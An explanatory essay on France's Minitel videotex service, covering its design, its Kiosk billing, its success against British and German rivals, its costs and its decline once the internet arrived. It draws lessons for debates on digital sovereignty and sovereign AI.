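# Minitel as a precedent for state-built digital infrastructure and sovereign AI

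## What Minitel was and how it worked

Minitel was an online service that the French state telephone administration opened to the public in 1982 and its successor, France Télécom, closed in 2012. Subscribers plugged a small terminal with a screen and keyboard into the telephone line and used it to look up phone numbers, book trains, check a bank balance or chat with strangers. The service ran on videotex, a system that sends pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line to a screen and sends the user's keystrokes back. Strictly, "Minitel" was the name of the terminal and the service was called Télétel, but the French used "Minitel" for both.

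People who argue about European technology policy draw two lessons from Minitel: that a state can build digital infrastructure for a whole country, and do it early, and that a closed national system becomes isolated when the rest of the world adopts something else. Both lessons now appear in debates about digital sovereignty and sovereign AI. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or bloc to run its essential digital systems without depending on suppliers that a foreign government could direct. Sovereign AI means AI models, computing capacity and services that a state owns, hosts or can keep running under its own law. How far either lesson holds depends a good deal on which parts of Minitel the state controlled.

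### Why France built it

In the late 1960s France had thirteen telephones for every hundred inhabitants, compared with twenty-one in Britain and nearly fifty in Sweden and the United States, according to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*, a history of early online services. In 1967 operators still connected calls by hand on a quarter of the network. Gérard Théry set out to catch up after he took over the Direction générale des télécommunications (DGT), the telephone arm of the post and telecommunications ministry, in the mid-1970s. *France's Experience with the Minitel* (OECD, 1998) describes a plan for 14 million new lines in seven years. The share of homes with a telephone reached 74 per cent by 1981 and 95 per cent by 1989. The DGT wanted traffic for the modern network it would soon have.

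Computers were the other worry. In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior finance inspector, to study how computers would affect French society. Nora and a younger colleague, Alain Minc, delivered their report in January 1978. Its English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc 1980), put the American share of computers installed in France in 1975 at 83.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Germany, 60.5 in Britain and 45 in Japan.

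Nora and Minc thought the fight over computer manufacturing had already ended, and that a government which put all its effort there would be opposing "yesterday's IBM". IBM, with 60 to 70 per cent of the world market, was moving into satellites and data transmission. A company that both sold the machines and ran the network could lock customers in by imposing its own protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Nora and Minc therefore argued that the state should control the network and the standards for connecting to it. They made a similar argument about data banks, warning that a country that relied on American ones would in time let others organise its knowledge.

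They proposed a single communications ministry to coordinate the DGT, the broadcasting agency and the space agency. They wanted the DGT to separate from the post office, become a more flexible national company, and make a success of Transpac, the public data network then about to open. They also wanted France to take part in a European satellite effort. They did not want the DGT to run everything on top of the network, because they thought it was too big and slow to guess what small customers would want. They thought it should support the companies that could.

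They also argued that France could bargain with IBM only in alliance with other countries' telephone administrations. They held that "a complete absence of standards would be better than purely national rules," because such rules would cut French firms off from foreign services and make their equipment impossible to export.

The main choices behind Minitel were made before Nora and Minc's report. *The Era of Fragmentation* dates the DGT's turn to videotex to the autumn of 1977, some months earlier, as a response to a British system. Théry was then keener on a national fax service, but his development office had already decided that independent firms would host the services and that the DGT would supply a free, purpose-built terminal instead of using the family television. Using the television would also have meant negotiating with the broadcasting agency. Nora and Minc supplied a national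 purpose, and with it the political backing to fund the system on a large scale.

### Dates and owners

The DGT ran its first technical tests in 1977. In July 1980 it tested experimental terminals with 55 customers in Saint-Malo, in Brittany, and in the spring of 1981 it began a trial with some 4,000 terminals across the surrounding department, Ille-et-Vilaine. The national service began in October 1982, though some accounts date it to 1983, when terminals began to reach homes in large numbers. France Télécom shut it down on 30 June 2012.

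Minitel's operator, the DGT, took the name France Télécom in 1988 and separated from the post office in 1991. The government sold its first shares in the company in 1997, so Minitel grew to its full size, and began to decline, while the operator was still wholly state-owned. *The Era of Fragmentation* dates the privatisation to 1988, which is nine years too early.

### One session, from dialling to disconnection

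IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* (Mailland and Driscoll, 2017) describes how a user who wanted a train ticket connected to the service. The user picked up the telephone and dialled 3615. The call went over the ordinary telephone network to a nearby exchange, where a gateway (*point d'accès vidéotex*, or PAVI) answered with an audible tone. The user then put the handset back, and the terminal and the exchange agreed on a connection. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988) gives line speeds of 1,200 bits a second for pages sent to the screen and 75 for the user's typing. A full screen held 960 characters, in 24 rows of 40, so at about ten bits a character it took eight seconds to fill.

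The gateway then prompted the user for the name of a service. The user typed SNCF, the initials of the national railway, and the gateway opened a virtual circuit, a path that the network sets up and manages for one session, across Transpac to the railway's computer. Rémi Després, Transpac's main architect, explained the choice of virtual circuits in Schafer's *An Interview with Rémi Després* (2012). Most messages at the time were a few characters long. If every packet had carried the full addresses of sender and receiver, as in the datagram method that the internet uses, the addresses would have taken up much of the capacity of an expensive line. With a virtual circuit, the caller gave the address once, and each later packet carried only a two-byte connection number. Because the network tracked which connection each packet belonged to, it could also slow a sender down before the queues overflowed.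 Transpac charged by volume, and Després did not think customers would pay for data that the network might drop.

From there, the railway's own computer, the host, sent timetables and took the booking, while the DGT's equipment only carried the characters. When the user hung up, the circuit closed and the charge went on the household's next telephone bill. The user gave no password or card number. The bill showed one total for the period and did not list the services, and the railway learned who had called only if the caller typed a name.

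Transpac began as a network for businesses. Schafer (2005), in *Évolution du nombre d'accès directs commerciaux à Transpac (1979–1985)*, traces it to pressure from large companies that were considering building their own shared data network on lines leased from the state. The DGT responded in 1977 by setting up a company under private law. The state owned 77 per cent of it, and large customers held some of the remaining capital. The network opened in December 1978 and charged the same regardless of distance, so a small firm in the provinces paid no more than one next door to the computer it was calling.

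In June 1985 Transpac, the business network that also carried household Minitel traffic, failed, and the disruption lasted about two weeks. Hart blames the evening rush, when people came home, called the leisure services at about the same time, failed to get through and kept redialling until the switches were overloaded. The surge of calls also exposed a dormant software fault. Early that year, by Schafer's figures, Minitel accounted for only 6 per cent of Transpac's traffic. The number of connection attempts, rather than the volume of data, probably caused the trouble, because a network of virtual circuits has to process every call before any data flows. The DGT slowed the delivery of terminals, asked users to avoid peak hours and added capacity. Transpac then separated Minitel traffic from that of its business customers so that heavy use of the chat rooms could no longer interrupt bank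 transactions.

### The Kiosk bill

In 1984 the DGT introduced the billing system, called the Kiosk after the newspaper stands on French streets. The operator charged users for connection time, kept a share and paid the rest to the service provider. According to an annotation to the online copy of Hart's article, the telephone exchange already counted a subscriber's calls in pulses, and the pulses came faster during a Kiosk session. Transpac logged the connection time for each service, and the operator paid providers accordingly.

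The code that the user dialled set the price band. The OECD lists three hourly rates for 3615, compiled from documents of 1991 and 1995: 50.05, 58.40 and 75.10 francs. At the middle rate, and leaving tax aside, a half-hour session works out like this:

- the user paid 58.40 ÷ 2 = 29.20 francs;
- the operator kept about a third, 9.73 francs;
- the provider received the other 19.47 francs.

The DGT's one-third share is approximate. Hart puts it at roughly 30 per cent in the mid-1980s, while *The Era of Fragmentation* gives a base rate of 60 francs an hour, with 40 going to the service and 20 to the DGT. The terms were attractive to new providers, who did not have to send invoices or chase bad debts. The OECD puts the minimum cost of starting a service at about 100,000 francs, which a provider could recover from about 5,100 half-hour sessions at 19.47 francs each. Sutherland (1991), in *Minitel*,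 considered the Kiosk tariff the system's most important feature for the creation of new services.

### What the state controlled and what it left open

State control was heavy in the middle of the system and much lighter at its edges.

| Layer | What the state or its operator decided | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Specification, bulk orders, free loan of the basic model | Manufacture, add-ons, software that made a PC behave like a Minitel |
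| Gateway | Access numbers and service codes | Nothing |
| Network | Transpac, its protocol and its routing | Nothing; hosts could not connect directly to one another |
| Billing | Price bands, collection, the operator's share | A provider's choice of band |
| Host | Approval of each one, and the format of its output | Ownership, hardware, operating system, software |
| Content | Who qualified for the Kiosk, and the removal of illegal services | Everything else, with the provider liable for it |

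The French government hoped that Minitel would create a market for French computers as well as French terminals. But service providers were free to choose their own host computers, and they wanted machines that ran Unix, an operating system well suited to serving many users at once. Groupe Bull, the national computer maker, did not offer enough support for Unix, so they bought from AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments instead. Mailland and Driscoll conclude in IEEE Spectrum that Minitel increased the American presence in French telecommunications. France kept control of the network, as Nora and Minc had urged, but became more dependent on foreign computers, a market they believed France had already lost.

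To meter sessions and pay providers, the operator needed all traffic to pass through its own network, so each host had to be connected individually, with the state's permission. According to Hart, permission was fairly easy to get, and the DGT helped new providers with programming. It approved news services among the first, hoping to win over newspapers that saw Minitel as a threat.

According to Mailland and Driscoll, lobbying by the print industry also led the state to reserve the Kiosk for established publishers. Anyone could in principle offer a service on Télétel, but only a publisher could have the telephone company collect the money. Entrepreneurs quickly got around the rule by printing sham newspapers, known as the "ghost press", to qualify as publishers, or by buying access from someone who already had it. The administration mostly connected them without objection and took its third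 of the money.

It is hard to say how strictly the rule was applied. Hart counted only 414 of about 2,000 services on the Kiosk in 1986, so the restriction did not cover most of the system. His examples of Kiosk services from December 1985 include the railway, a bank and a wine seller, none of which was a newspaper. He took them from the general Télétel directory, so a few may have used other codes. If they were on the Kiosk, either the rule had loosened within about two years or ordinary companies were already joining under a publisher's name.

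### Public platform or walled garden

Mailland and Driscoll call Minitel "a public platform for private innovation". They mean that the state built and ran the shared parts, and private firms competed on top of them under neutral rules. They write that the network treated services alike, and that the administration had to follow a procedure to bar a service for breaking the law. The provider could sue if the administration acted arbitrarily. A chapter title in their book, *Minitel* (2017), sums up this position as "Not End to End, but Open". "End to end" refers to the internet's principle of leaving control with the computers at the edges of the network.

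The notice for the speakers' MIT talk, *Platforms in the Public Interest*, presents Minitel as a model for the internet's future. Accounts without that aim agree with the speakers about the architecture. According to the OECD, France Télécom ran the network and handled payments, providers were responsible for content, and host operators supplied the machines.

Their reading conflicts with a common description of Minitel as a walled garden, an online system whose operator decides who may offer services on it. The label is literally accurate, since hosts needed approval to go live and had no other gateway to use. The OECD also calls Télétel a closed network, inaccessible from outside, and gives that as one reason businesses trusted it with their data.

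Minitel differed from what the term usually brings to mind, which is something like CompuServe, an American service of the same period that kept everything on its own computers and chose what to put there. The DGT did not own the hosts or commission what was on them, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 20,000 services. Users could also bypass the system and dial any compatible computer directly from the terminal over the telephone network, although few did and the Kiosk did not cover such calls. *The Era of Fragmentation* suggests a national park as a better comparison, because the authorities control the boundary and charge at the gate, but visitors go where they like inside.

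Someone starting a paid Minitel service in 1985 needed the state's approval and, under the press rule, a newspaper, either real or faked convincingly enough to pass. Once connected, the provider could run the service on a Commodore Amiga. The network operator kept a third of the revenue, so it had good reason to leave the service running.

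## Why Minitel spread when other countries' systems did not

In the late 1970s the telephone administrations of Britain, West Germany and France set out to bring videotex into ordinary homes. They wanted more traffic on their networks and more orders for their domestic manufacturers, and they started with similar technology and funding. By 1990 France had more than five million terminals in service, while Germany's Bildschirmtext (BTX) had 250,000 subscribers and Britain's Prestel about 150,000.

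In *The Dynamics of Videotex Development in Britain, France and Germany* (1991), Schneider, Charon and colleagues compared the three countries' systems, with a research team in each country. They found no sign that the French wanted videotex more than their neighbours did. Britain had more telephones and televisions per head, a larger service sector and a faster take-up of personal computers, so if demand had decided the outcome, Britain's Prestel should have spread furthest. Prestel also had a head start, with a public service in London from autumn 1979. They attribute the different outcomes to how each administration designed and launched its system.

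### How large the gap was

The OECD compiled the following figures from France Télécom's newsletters, except for the number of services in 1983, which comes from *The Era of Fragmentation*. The hours do not include use of the electronic telephone directory.

| October | Terminals | Services | Hours online per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 120,000 | 142 | not counted |
| 1987 | 3.37 million | 7,196 | 52.4 million |
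| 1989 | 5.06 million | 12,377 | 70.1 million |
| 1993 | 6.49 million | 23,227 | 89.7 million |

The figures for 1985 are less reliable. The OECD reports 1.9 million terminals in October, while Hart reports 1.3 million at the end of December. The number is very unlikely to have fallen by a third between those dates.

Counts of Minitel terminals are not directly comparable with counts of Prestel or BTX subscribers, because those subscribers had chosen to pay, whereas a Minitel was free and could go unused. Dividing total hours of use by the number of terminals gives about 18 minutes a week per Minitel in 1987 and 16 in 1993, which is light use. Even though the terminal was free, better-off and better-educated households were far more likely to have one.

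Counts of Prestel subscribers also vary. Feenberg's *From Information to Communication* gives 76,000 after five years, and *The Era of Fragmentation* reports that the total never reached 100,000. Even on the highest estimate, France had more than thirty times as many terminals as Prestel had subscribers.

### Who paid for the terminal

Britain and Germany planned to use the television set, which almost 80 per cent of households already owned. But subscribers had to buy a new set with a special decoder. Manufacturers could not make these sets cheaply until they sold in volume, households would not buy them until there was something worth reading, and publishers would not build databases until there were readers.

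The DGT broke the deadlock by ordering terminals in bulk and lending them out. The British and German administrations instead tried to create a market by persuading each group that the others were about to join, which required optimistic forecasts. The British Post Office predicted that Prestel would have 6.5 million users by 1985 and 11 million by 1989, but at the end of 1981 it had a tenth of the number predicted for that date. A 1984 German forecast for BTX was 3.6 million users in 1990, fourteen times the actual figure. A 1980 French forecast was for only one million users by 1990. The DGT had less need to persuade others with high forecasts because it was buying the terminals itself.

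In 1981 Germany adopted a display standard too elaborate for its time, which raised the price of the sets and delayed the launch. Canada's communications department unveiled Telidon, a system for drawing detailed colour pictures, in 1978, and it became the basis of NAPLPS, the North American graphics standard. Hart notes that two American services built on NAPLPS, Viewtron and Gateway, closed for lack of interest from advertisers. The Minitel's cruder black-and-white graphics filled the screen faster and took less work to program. Bell Canada's later service, Alex, which ran from 1988 to 1994, was closer to the French model, but it charged subscribers rent for the terminal.

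Hart calls the decision to lend the basic terminal free "probably the single most important reason" for Minitel's success, and credits Jean-Paul Maury, the DGT's head of videotex development, with making it. He concludes that the French succeeded by lowering the cost of entry for both users and service providers, but he does not try to estimate how much each measure contributed. His article describes the system and makes brief comparisons to other countries. Most of its data came from a presentation at a sales meeting of CIT-Alcatel, whose subsidiary made the terminals.

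In 1986 the German post office began supplying a simple dedicated terminal, the Multitel, but BTX still grew slowly, so replacing the television was not enough. France Télécom also took Minitel technology to Belgium, Ireland and San Francisco, where the service was called 101 Online. None of these ventures gave terminals away, and none spread nearly as widely as Minitel did in France.

Lending terminals was a smaller step for the DGT than it may seem, because telephone administrations had long included the handset in the subscription. The DGT could still do this when its British and German counterparts no longer could. It had just modernised the telephone network, which gave it prestige and more political freedom to act. British Telecom, by contrast, faced competition from 1981 and then privatisation. French television makers were weak and used to state orders, so they could not insist that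 the service use television sets as terminals.

### The directory and the tariff

The DGT gave people a reason to switch the terminal on by putting the telephone directory on it. The first few minutes of each search were free. In the early years people used the directory for an average of about 20 minutes a month per terminal, and in a 1988 survey 85 per cent of Minitel users had consulted it in the previous month. Prestel and BTX had no such service and depended on private firms to supply something people wanted.

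That comparison supports the idea that the directory helped Minitel spread, but the directory and the free terminals arrived together, and each justified the other. Feenberg regards the directory as an excuse for putting a huge number of terminals in people's homes. It still accounted for about a fifth of all traffic in 1994, which suggests it was more than an excuse.

Pricing also differed. Prestel and BTX subscribers paid a standing charge whether or not they used the system, and often paid again for individual pages. German consumer rules required BTX users to confirm before viewing certain pages. Minitel users paid no subscription, because the per-minute rate in effect included the standing charge. At first, one rate covered a wide range of services, and users could browse without making a decision at every screen.

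The Kiosk stood out for its simple tariff. It is often praised for paying service providers through the telephone bill, but the German and British administrations also collected money for providers and passed on a share. The best evidence for the tariff's effect comes from France. According to Hart, Kiosk revenue rose from about 10 million francs in the first two months of 1985 to more than 80 million in the last two. The number of terminals roughly doubled between April and December, so revenue per terminal rose several times over, which free distribution alone cannot explain.

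### Hosts and chat rooms

Prestel kept all its pages on the Post Office's own computers and did not connect outside machines until 1982. Users could look things up and do little else. The Germans saw the problem and allowed outside connections from 1984, but IBM had designed the system around its own closed protocols, and connecting a computer to it was extremely expensive. German business associations also favored central storage because they thought it would protect small information providers from rich ones, and the post office favored it to keep the federal states, which regulated the media, from controlling its databases.

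Between 1985 and 1989 the number of information providers on BTX fell from 4,000 to 3,300, while the number of services on Minitel, where providers ran their own hosts, rose more than sixfold. The number of providers on Prestel levelled off at about 1,250. Part of Minitel's growth may be due to easier admission, since the rule that favoured publishers ended in 1986, according to Feenberg.

Independent hosts also allowed messaging, a use the planners had barely considered. In 1982 hackers turned the technical-support channel of the information service Grétel into a messaging system. Its operators resisted somewhat, then adopted the idea and, in Feenberg's words, "made a fortune". Sexual chat rooms, the *messageries roses*, followed. By 1987 people were spending two million hours a month in them, close to half of all consumer use. At 60 francs an hour, that was roughly 120 million francs a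 month, including 40 million for the operator.

IEEE Spectrum describes how chat providers used *animatrices*, often young men posing as women, to keep customers online for as long as possible, sometimes with software that let them hold several conversations at once. Excluding the directory, the chat rooms' share of consumer time fell from 35 per cent in 1988 to 27 per cent in 1992, as people spent a larger share of their time on services for travel, shopping, jobs and training.

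The British and German videotex systems made conversation between users either impossible or very clumsy, so Schneider and colleagues reject French taste as the explanation for Minitel's spread.

### What the programme cost and earned

In 1977 the DGT expected to pay about $50 for each terminal. By the end of 1985 it was paying about 1,000 francs ($140). It had lent out 1.15 million terminals free and leased another 158,000 at 85 francs a month. Profits from the telephone network covered the losses, and no competitor could undercut the DGT in the meantime.

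The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, examined the programme in 1989. According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the court found that the programme had cost 8.3 billion francs by the end of 1987 and recovered 2.9 billion in savings, telephone traffic and other receipts, leaving a gap of nearly 5.4 billion. The court called the programme's profitability uncertain. Paul Quilès, the minister responsible, replied that the court had left out the net revenue from Transpac and that the programme needed more time to pay off.

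The ministry's own method, which a budget report by the Sénat followed that same autumn, gives a deficit of 4.1 billion francs for 1984 to 1987. It counts 650 million in Transpac receipts, which is only about half the difference from the court's figure. Spending before 1984 may account for some of the rest. The same accounts continue as follows, in millions of francs:

| | 1988 | 1989 (partly forecast) |
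|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 1,874 | 1,907 |
| of which terminal purchases | 1,030 | 1,149 |
| Total receipts | 1,772 | 2,290 |
| of which savings on paper directories and enquiry calls | 201 | 249 |
| of which Transpac's contribution | 287 | 327 |
| Balance | −102 | +383 |

The programme recorded its first surplus in 1989, but only because the ministry counted the directory savings and Transpac's contribution. Without them, it lost 193 million francs that year. Even with them, it was still about 3.8 billion francs short over the six years from 1984.

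Estimates of when Minitel broke even are further apart. Hart reported that revenue was expected to cover the subsidised terminals in four years. Lemaire, in *Le Minitel*, puts total investment at about 20 billion francs, 7 billion of it for terminals, and cites France Télécom's statement that it recovered the money in ten years. *The Era of Fragmentation* doubts that the system made an overall profit before the late 1990s, if it ever did. These estimates differ in scope, since Hart's covers only the terminals and Lemaire's total includes the whole project, including the directory.

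Supporters preferred to count the benefit to the wider economy. A study by the firm Tersud found that the sector produced 6 billion francs of value added in 1988, and the Sénat report that relayed the audit court's criticism cited this as a reason to continue. But value added does not measure the return on the state's money, and Tersud's figure included equipment suppliers, who were paid partly by the DGT itself. The annual accounts are better evidence. They show that the programme lost several billion francs while it was growing and had begun to cover its running costs by the end of the decade.

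### The industrial aims

Minitel did more for telephone users than for French industry. Telic-Alcatel, Matra and Radiotechnique built the terminals, and the orders kept their factories busy when demand for new telephone equipment was about to fall, which was one of the DGT's aims. Service providers mostly bought American computers, despite hopes that they would buy French ones.

Exports were supposed to repay much of the investment in France. A handful of countries adopted the Télétel standard, and Spanish banks and other firms bought tens of thousands of terminals. In the United States, Honeywell offered a Télétel service from Chicago, but ordinary American modems could not connect to the French network. By 1994 users in fifteen foreign countries were connecting to Minitel for 230,737 hours a year, half of them in Italy. That was about a quarter of one per cent of the 87 million French hours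 in the OECD's table, although the OECD's text describes it as a little over a quarter. The services were mostly in French and for people living in France, and nobody abroad paid to build an audience as the DGT had in France.

### Several causes and one success

*The French Videotex System Minitel* (Cats-Baril and Jelassi, 1994), a case study of how Télétel developed, also compares France with national systems that failed commercially. It attributes the French outcome to a mixture of politics, technical ability, inventive choices and a well-funded state-owned utility. The comparison cannot establish much more than that, because France had free terminals, a directory, no subscription, a simple tariff and independent hosts, while Prestel began with none of them. Any one of these differences, or any combination, could explain the outcome.

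The failures abroad also do not show whether Minitel spread because of its free terminals or because it allowed outside hosts. 101 Online had no free terminals and kept its data in a single office in San Francisco, so either could explain its failure equally well. BTX allowed outside hosts, but at a price few would pay, and it had to comply with strict media laws in every German state.

The countries also did not act independently of one another. In 1982 Roy Bright, who had worked on Prestel before becoming a manager at Télétel, listed the lessons of the British experience: users would not pay much of the cost, television makers would not commit themselves to a young market, and a centralised system could not adapt to different providers. France avoided all three mistakes partly because Britain had already made them. None of these countries, on a national scale, gave away terminals while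 keeping the content on its own computers, or opened the network to independent hosts while making people buy the terminal. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effect of free terminals from that of independent hosts.

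## Why the internet overtook Minitel, and whether Minitel delayed it in France

Critics of Minitel often say both that it could not compete with the internet and that it kept the French from using the internet. Minitel's traffic, prices and design explain much of why it lost. Showing that it delayed the internet in France is harder, because that depends on how quickly the French would have gone online without it.

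### From the 1993 peak to the closure

The OECD obtained these figures from France Télécom. They leave out the telephone directory, which added another 22 or 23 million hours a year.

| Year | Hours online (millions) | Calls (millions) | Average call (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 89.7 | 1,094 | 4.92 |
| 1994 | 87.0 | 1,130 | 4.62 |
| 1995 | 84.0 | 1,091 | 4.62 |
| 1996 | 85.0 | 1,118 | 4.50 |
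| 1997 | 83.0 | 1,157 | 4.30 |

IEEE Spectrum rounds the 1993 peak up to more than 90 million hours of use. Over the next four years, as the Web reached the public, hours fell by only 7 per cent while the number of calls rose to a new high, so the average call got shorter.

The internet can hardly have caused Minitel's levelling-off, because France had only about 500,000 internet users in 1996. Minitel seems to have run out of new users and uses before it had a serious competitor.

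The steep fall in Minitel use came later. In 2005 users made 351 million calls and spent 18.5 million hours online, about a fifth of the 1997 total, and traffic was shrinking by about 30 per cent a year. France Télécom planned to close the service in March 2009 but postponed this because the service still had 10 million connections a month. About 810,000 terminals remained in 2012, when it closed.

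### Old terminals on faster lines

By 1994 an ordinary telephone line could carry about 28,000 bits a second, according to *Les autoroutes de l'information*, a report to the prime minister (Théry, 1994). That was about 23 times the speed at which Minitel sent pages to the screen, so the terminals limited the service more than the lines did.

Someone with a personal computer could buy a faster modem, the device that connects a computer to the telephone line, while a Minitel user had to wait for France Télécom to design a better terminal and replace millions of old ones. The OECD concluded that a system distributed on this scale could advance only in large, expensive jumps. In the late 1990s the basic screen was still black and white, and users had no hypertext links and could not save what they read.

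They could also reach Minitel from a computer, with an add-on card or software that imitated the terminal. The number of these cards grew from 390,000 in 1993 to 1.3 million in 1996. But Olivier Crépin-Leblond, an internet specialist who dealt with France Télécom at the time, recalled on a mailing list in 2024 that the software was flimsy and that common 1990s modems connected unreliably at Minitel's old speeds.

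### The price of an hour

When France Télécom surveyed the public in 1994, 91 per cent said that Minitel should cost less and 82 per cent said that it should be faster. The two complaints were connected because the Kiosk charged for time. A slow, badly organised service could earn more than a quick one, at least until its customers gave up.

Whether the internet was cheaper than Minitel depended on how much someone used it. At the 1993 average of 16 minutes a week, Minitel cost about 68 francs a month at the middle 3615 rate of 58.40 francs an hour. The OECD put an internet subscription in 1997 at 55 to 150 francs a month, plus 15 francs an hour for the call, so the same amount of use would have cost 72 to 167 francs a month. The user also needed a computer and a modem, which together cost at least 6,000 francs.

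At ten hours a month, Minitel cost 584 francs and the internet between 205 and 300. The heaviest users, who brought in the most revenue per head, therefore had the most to gain by leaving. (The OECD also gives an average Minitel price of 184 francs an hour for consumer services, but that is more than twice the highest consumer rate in its own table.)

### Closed between hosts and at the border

Minitel hosts could not connect directly to one another, and France Télécom had to approve each one. On the Web, an author could link to a page on any other connected computer without permission from its owner or a telephone company. The number of Minitel services rose only from 25,100 to 25,201 between 1995 and 1997, whereas the number of French websites tripled in one year, from 10,000 to 30,000.

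These counts are not quite comparable, because a website could be one person's hobby page, while most Minitel services were meant to make money. Approval was fairly easy to get, so the permit requirement alone cannot explain why the number of Minitel services stayed flat. A new service also had to find nearly all its customers in France, in a market that had stopped growing.

Minitel also lacked a general e-mail service like the internet's. The OECD suggests that the operator avoided developing one because it would have taken business from the post and the telephone. E-mail became one of the main reasons French people connected to the internet. France Télécom later gave Minitel users e-mail addresses they could use to write to internet users.

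France Télécom's larger response was a new terminal, planned for 1999, that would connect to both Minitel and the internet and cost 2,000 to 3,000 francs. The first version would not have handled sound or moving images. The company was also abandoning the free distribution that had put the original Minitel in millions of homes.

### Cyclades and the datagram

France had also worked on the approach that the internet adopted. In the early 1970s Louis Pouzin, an engineer at IRIA, the state's computing research institute, led the team that built an experimental network called Cyclades. It sent data as datagrams, packets that travel independently. The computers at each end put them back in order and resent any that went missing, so the network could stay simple. Krim (2023), in *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, an essay on France's loss of digital independence, credits Pouzin with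 the idea.

The DGT preferred virtual circuits and backed Transpac, and the state stopped funding Cyclades in the late 1970s. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, the American engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, drew on Pouzin's work. They adopted datagrams and relied on the computers at the network's edges to make sure messages arrived.

The DGT's choice was reasonable for the short messages and expensive lines of the 1970s, and Transpac carried Minitel for nearly 30 years. But the choice became a handicap as data grew cheaper to send, because the gateways, billing and hosts' connections all relied on the same arrangement, and changing one part meant changing the others. On a datagram network, programmers could introduce a new service by writing software for the computers at each end.

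Virtual circuits were only part of the problem. France Télécom also kept a monochrome screen and charged by the minute, neither of which virtual circuits required.

It would also be wrong to blame the outcome simply on a state having picked a standard. The American Defense Department paid for much of the early internet, and the OECD points out that public authorities and a few companies settled TCP/IP between them. What mattered more, in its view, was that others could freely adopt and build on the internet's standard, while France had shielded Minitel's from competition. (It is less reliable on the engineering: it lists packet switching among the advances that Minitel missed, although Transpac had switched packets from the start.)

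A state that needs a working network now may have to choose a design before it knows which will last. France could have kept funding datagram research while it built Transpac.

### What Théry wrote in 1994

In February 1994 Prime Minister Édouard Balladur asked Gérard Théry, who had run the DGT when it created Minitel, to advise on "information highways". Théry recommended replacing most of the copper telephone network with optical fibre, which could carry video in both directions to every home and business.

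Théry's report is now best known for its judgement that the internet was badly suited to commercial services. He said it had no security system, no guarantee that messages would arrive, no directory, and no means of billing apart from subscriptions. He also said that internet services worldwide earned a twelfth of Minitel's revenue, which he put at 7 billion francs a year. That would put the internet's revenue at less than 600 million francs.

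The full passage is less dismissive than the famous line. Théry called the internet a forerunner of the information highways, noted that it had more than 20 million users, and wrote that its low cost and wide reach were helping it take hold worldwide. He concluded that it could not be the world's information highway on its own in the long term.

The faults he listed were real, but he wrongly treated them as limits of the network. Programmers and companies could deal with many of them by adding encryption, search engines and card payments on top of it. He also objected that the internet did not guarantee delivery, the same objection Transpac's engineers had made to datagrams in the 1970s.

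Théry acknowledged that Minitel was slow and silent, with a small screen and no colour, and that its format had hardly changed in 15 years. But he thought the internet had succeeded in America only because the country had nothing like Minitel, which he blamed on a judge who had barred the regional telephone companies from offering information services. The ban did not apply to newspaper publishers, but their videotex services, Viewtron and Gateway, still failed.

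Other governments were also slow to foresee the internet's rise. According to Krim, the Clinton administration wanted large publishing, computer and telephone companies to run closed interactive services, partly on the French model, until internet access providers and the Netscape browser overtook the plan.

### What Jospin said at Hourtin

Lionel Jospin, who had become prime minister that June, spoke about the internet on 25 August 1997 at a communications conference in Hourtin, in south-western France. People often remember the speech as the moment a French government admitted that Minitel had held the country back. Kessler (1997) translated the speech into English in *new Prime Min-> Internet a priority of France, pt.1/2*, a message to a librarians' mailing list.

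Jospin's wording was more cautious. He said that Minitel was confined to France and technically limited, and that it risked gradually becoming a brake on new applications ("risque de constituer progressivement un frein", as quoted by the OECD). He asked France Télécom to encourage services to move to the internet and said that government departments should go first.

Earlier in the speech he had acknowledged that France was behind and given three causes: a weak computer industry, too little good material in French, and poor support for small, innovative firms. He did not include Minitel among them, and listed France's experience with it as one of the strengths the country could build on.

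In *Goodbye Minitel, welcome to the internet*, Bellon (2020) treats the speech as a turning point in a country where Minitel lingered and officials were reluctant to adopt the internet. Soon after the speech, Jean-Luc Archambault, an industry ministry official, told the Sénat that public services could lead the way by moving from Minitel to the internet, where people could use them for free.

### Did Minitel hold France back?

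France was behind in the equipment people needed to go online. In 1995, by the OECD's figures, 14.3 per cent of French households had a computer, compared with 25.5 per cent in the United States, 25 per cent in Germany and 20.8 per cent in Britain. Only 1 per cent of French households had a computer with a modem, compared with 4 per cent in Britain and 15.4 per cent in the United States. The gap in computer ownership between France and the United States had been smaller in 1990, when 11 per cent of French households and 15 per cent of American ones had a computer, so France fell further behind while Minitel was at its height.

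Direct figures for internet use are less reliable. The OECD reports 500,000 French users in 1996, but it also reports that 7.5 per cent of households connected regularly. That would be well over a million homes, so the two figures cannot both be right.

France had Minitel and adopted the internet late, but this does not prove that Minitel caused the delay. Home computers were about as rare in Italy (14 per cent) and Spain (12 per cent) as in France, and neither country had an online service with anything like Minitel's audience. Comparing French homes with and without a Minitel would not settle the question either, because better-off households were more likely to have both a Minitel and a computer.

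There is better evidence that Minitel gave people reasons to wait before adopting the internet. A household that looked up a few train times and phone numbers each week could do so on a free terminal for no more than the cost of an internet subscription. France Télécom also had a reason to wait, since its 1997 Kiosk revenue of 2.9 billion francs came to about 35 francs per hour of Minitel use, compared with 15 francs in call charges for an hour on the internet.

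Days after the Hourtin speech, France Télécom's chairman, Michel Bon, told *Le Monde* that the transition offered an unhoped-for opportunity to charge by time. Crépin-Leblond remembers presenting the internet to senior managers at the company's headquarters that year. He writes that they laughed because the internet was in English, required a computer and offered for free what Minitel charged for. This is one man's memory after 27 years, but it fits with what Bon was saying in public.

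Louis Roncin, who headed the service providers' trade association, said that most providers wanted to keep Minitel because it would shield them from internet competition while they adapted.

But France would have faced other obstacles even without Minitel. Computers were expensive, most of the internet was in English, and people paid by the hour for the telephone call that connected them. French law also restricted the encryption that online shops needed to protect payments, though Jospin promised at Hourtin to relax those restrictions.

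Minitel most likely slowed internet adoption among some households and companies for a few years in the mid-to-late 1990s. A shortage of home computers, which Minitel only partly explains, also slowed it. The size of the delay is unknown. Measuring it would take yearly figures for household internet use well into the 2000s, from France and from countries with similar incomes and computer ownership.

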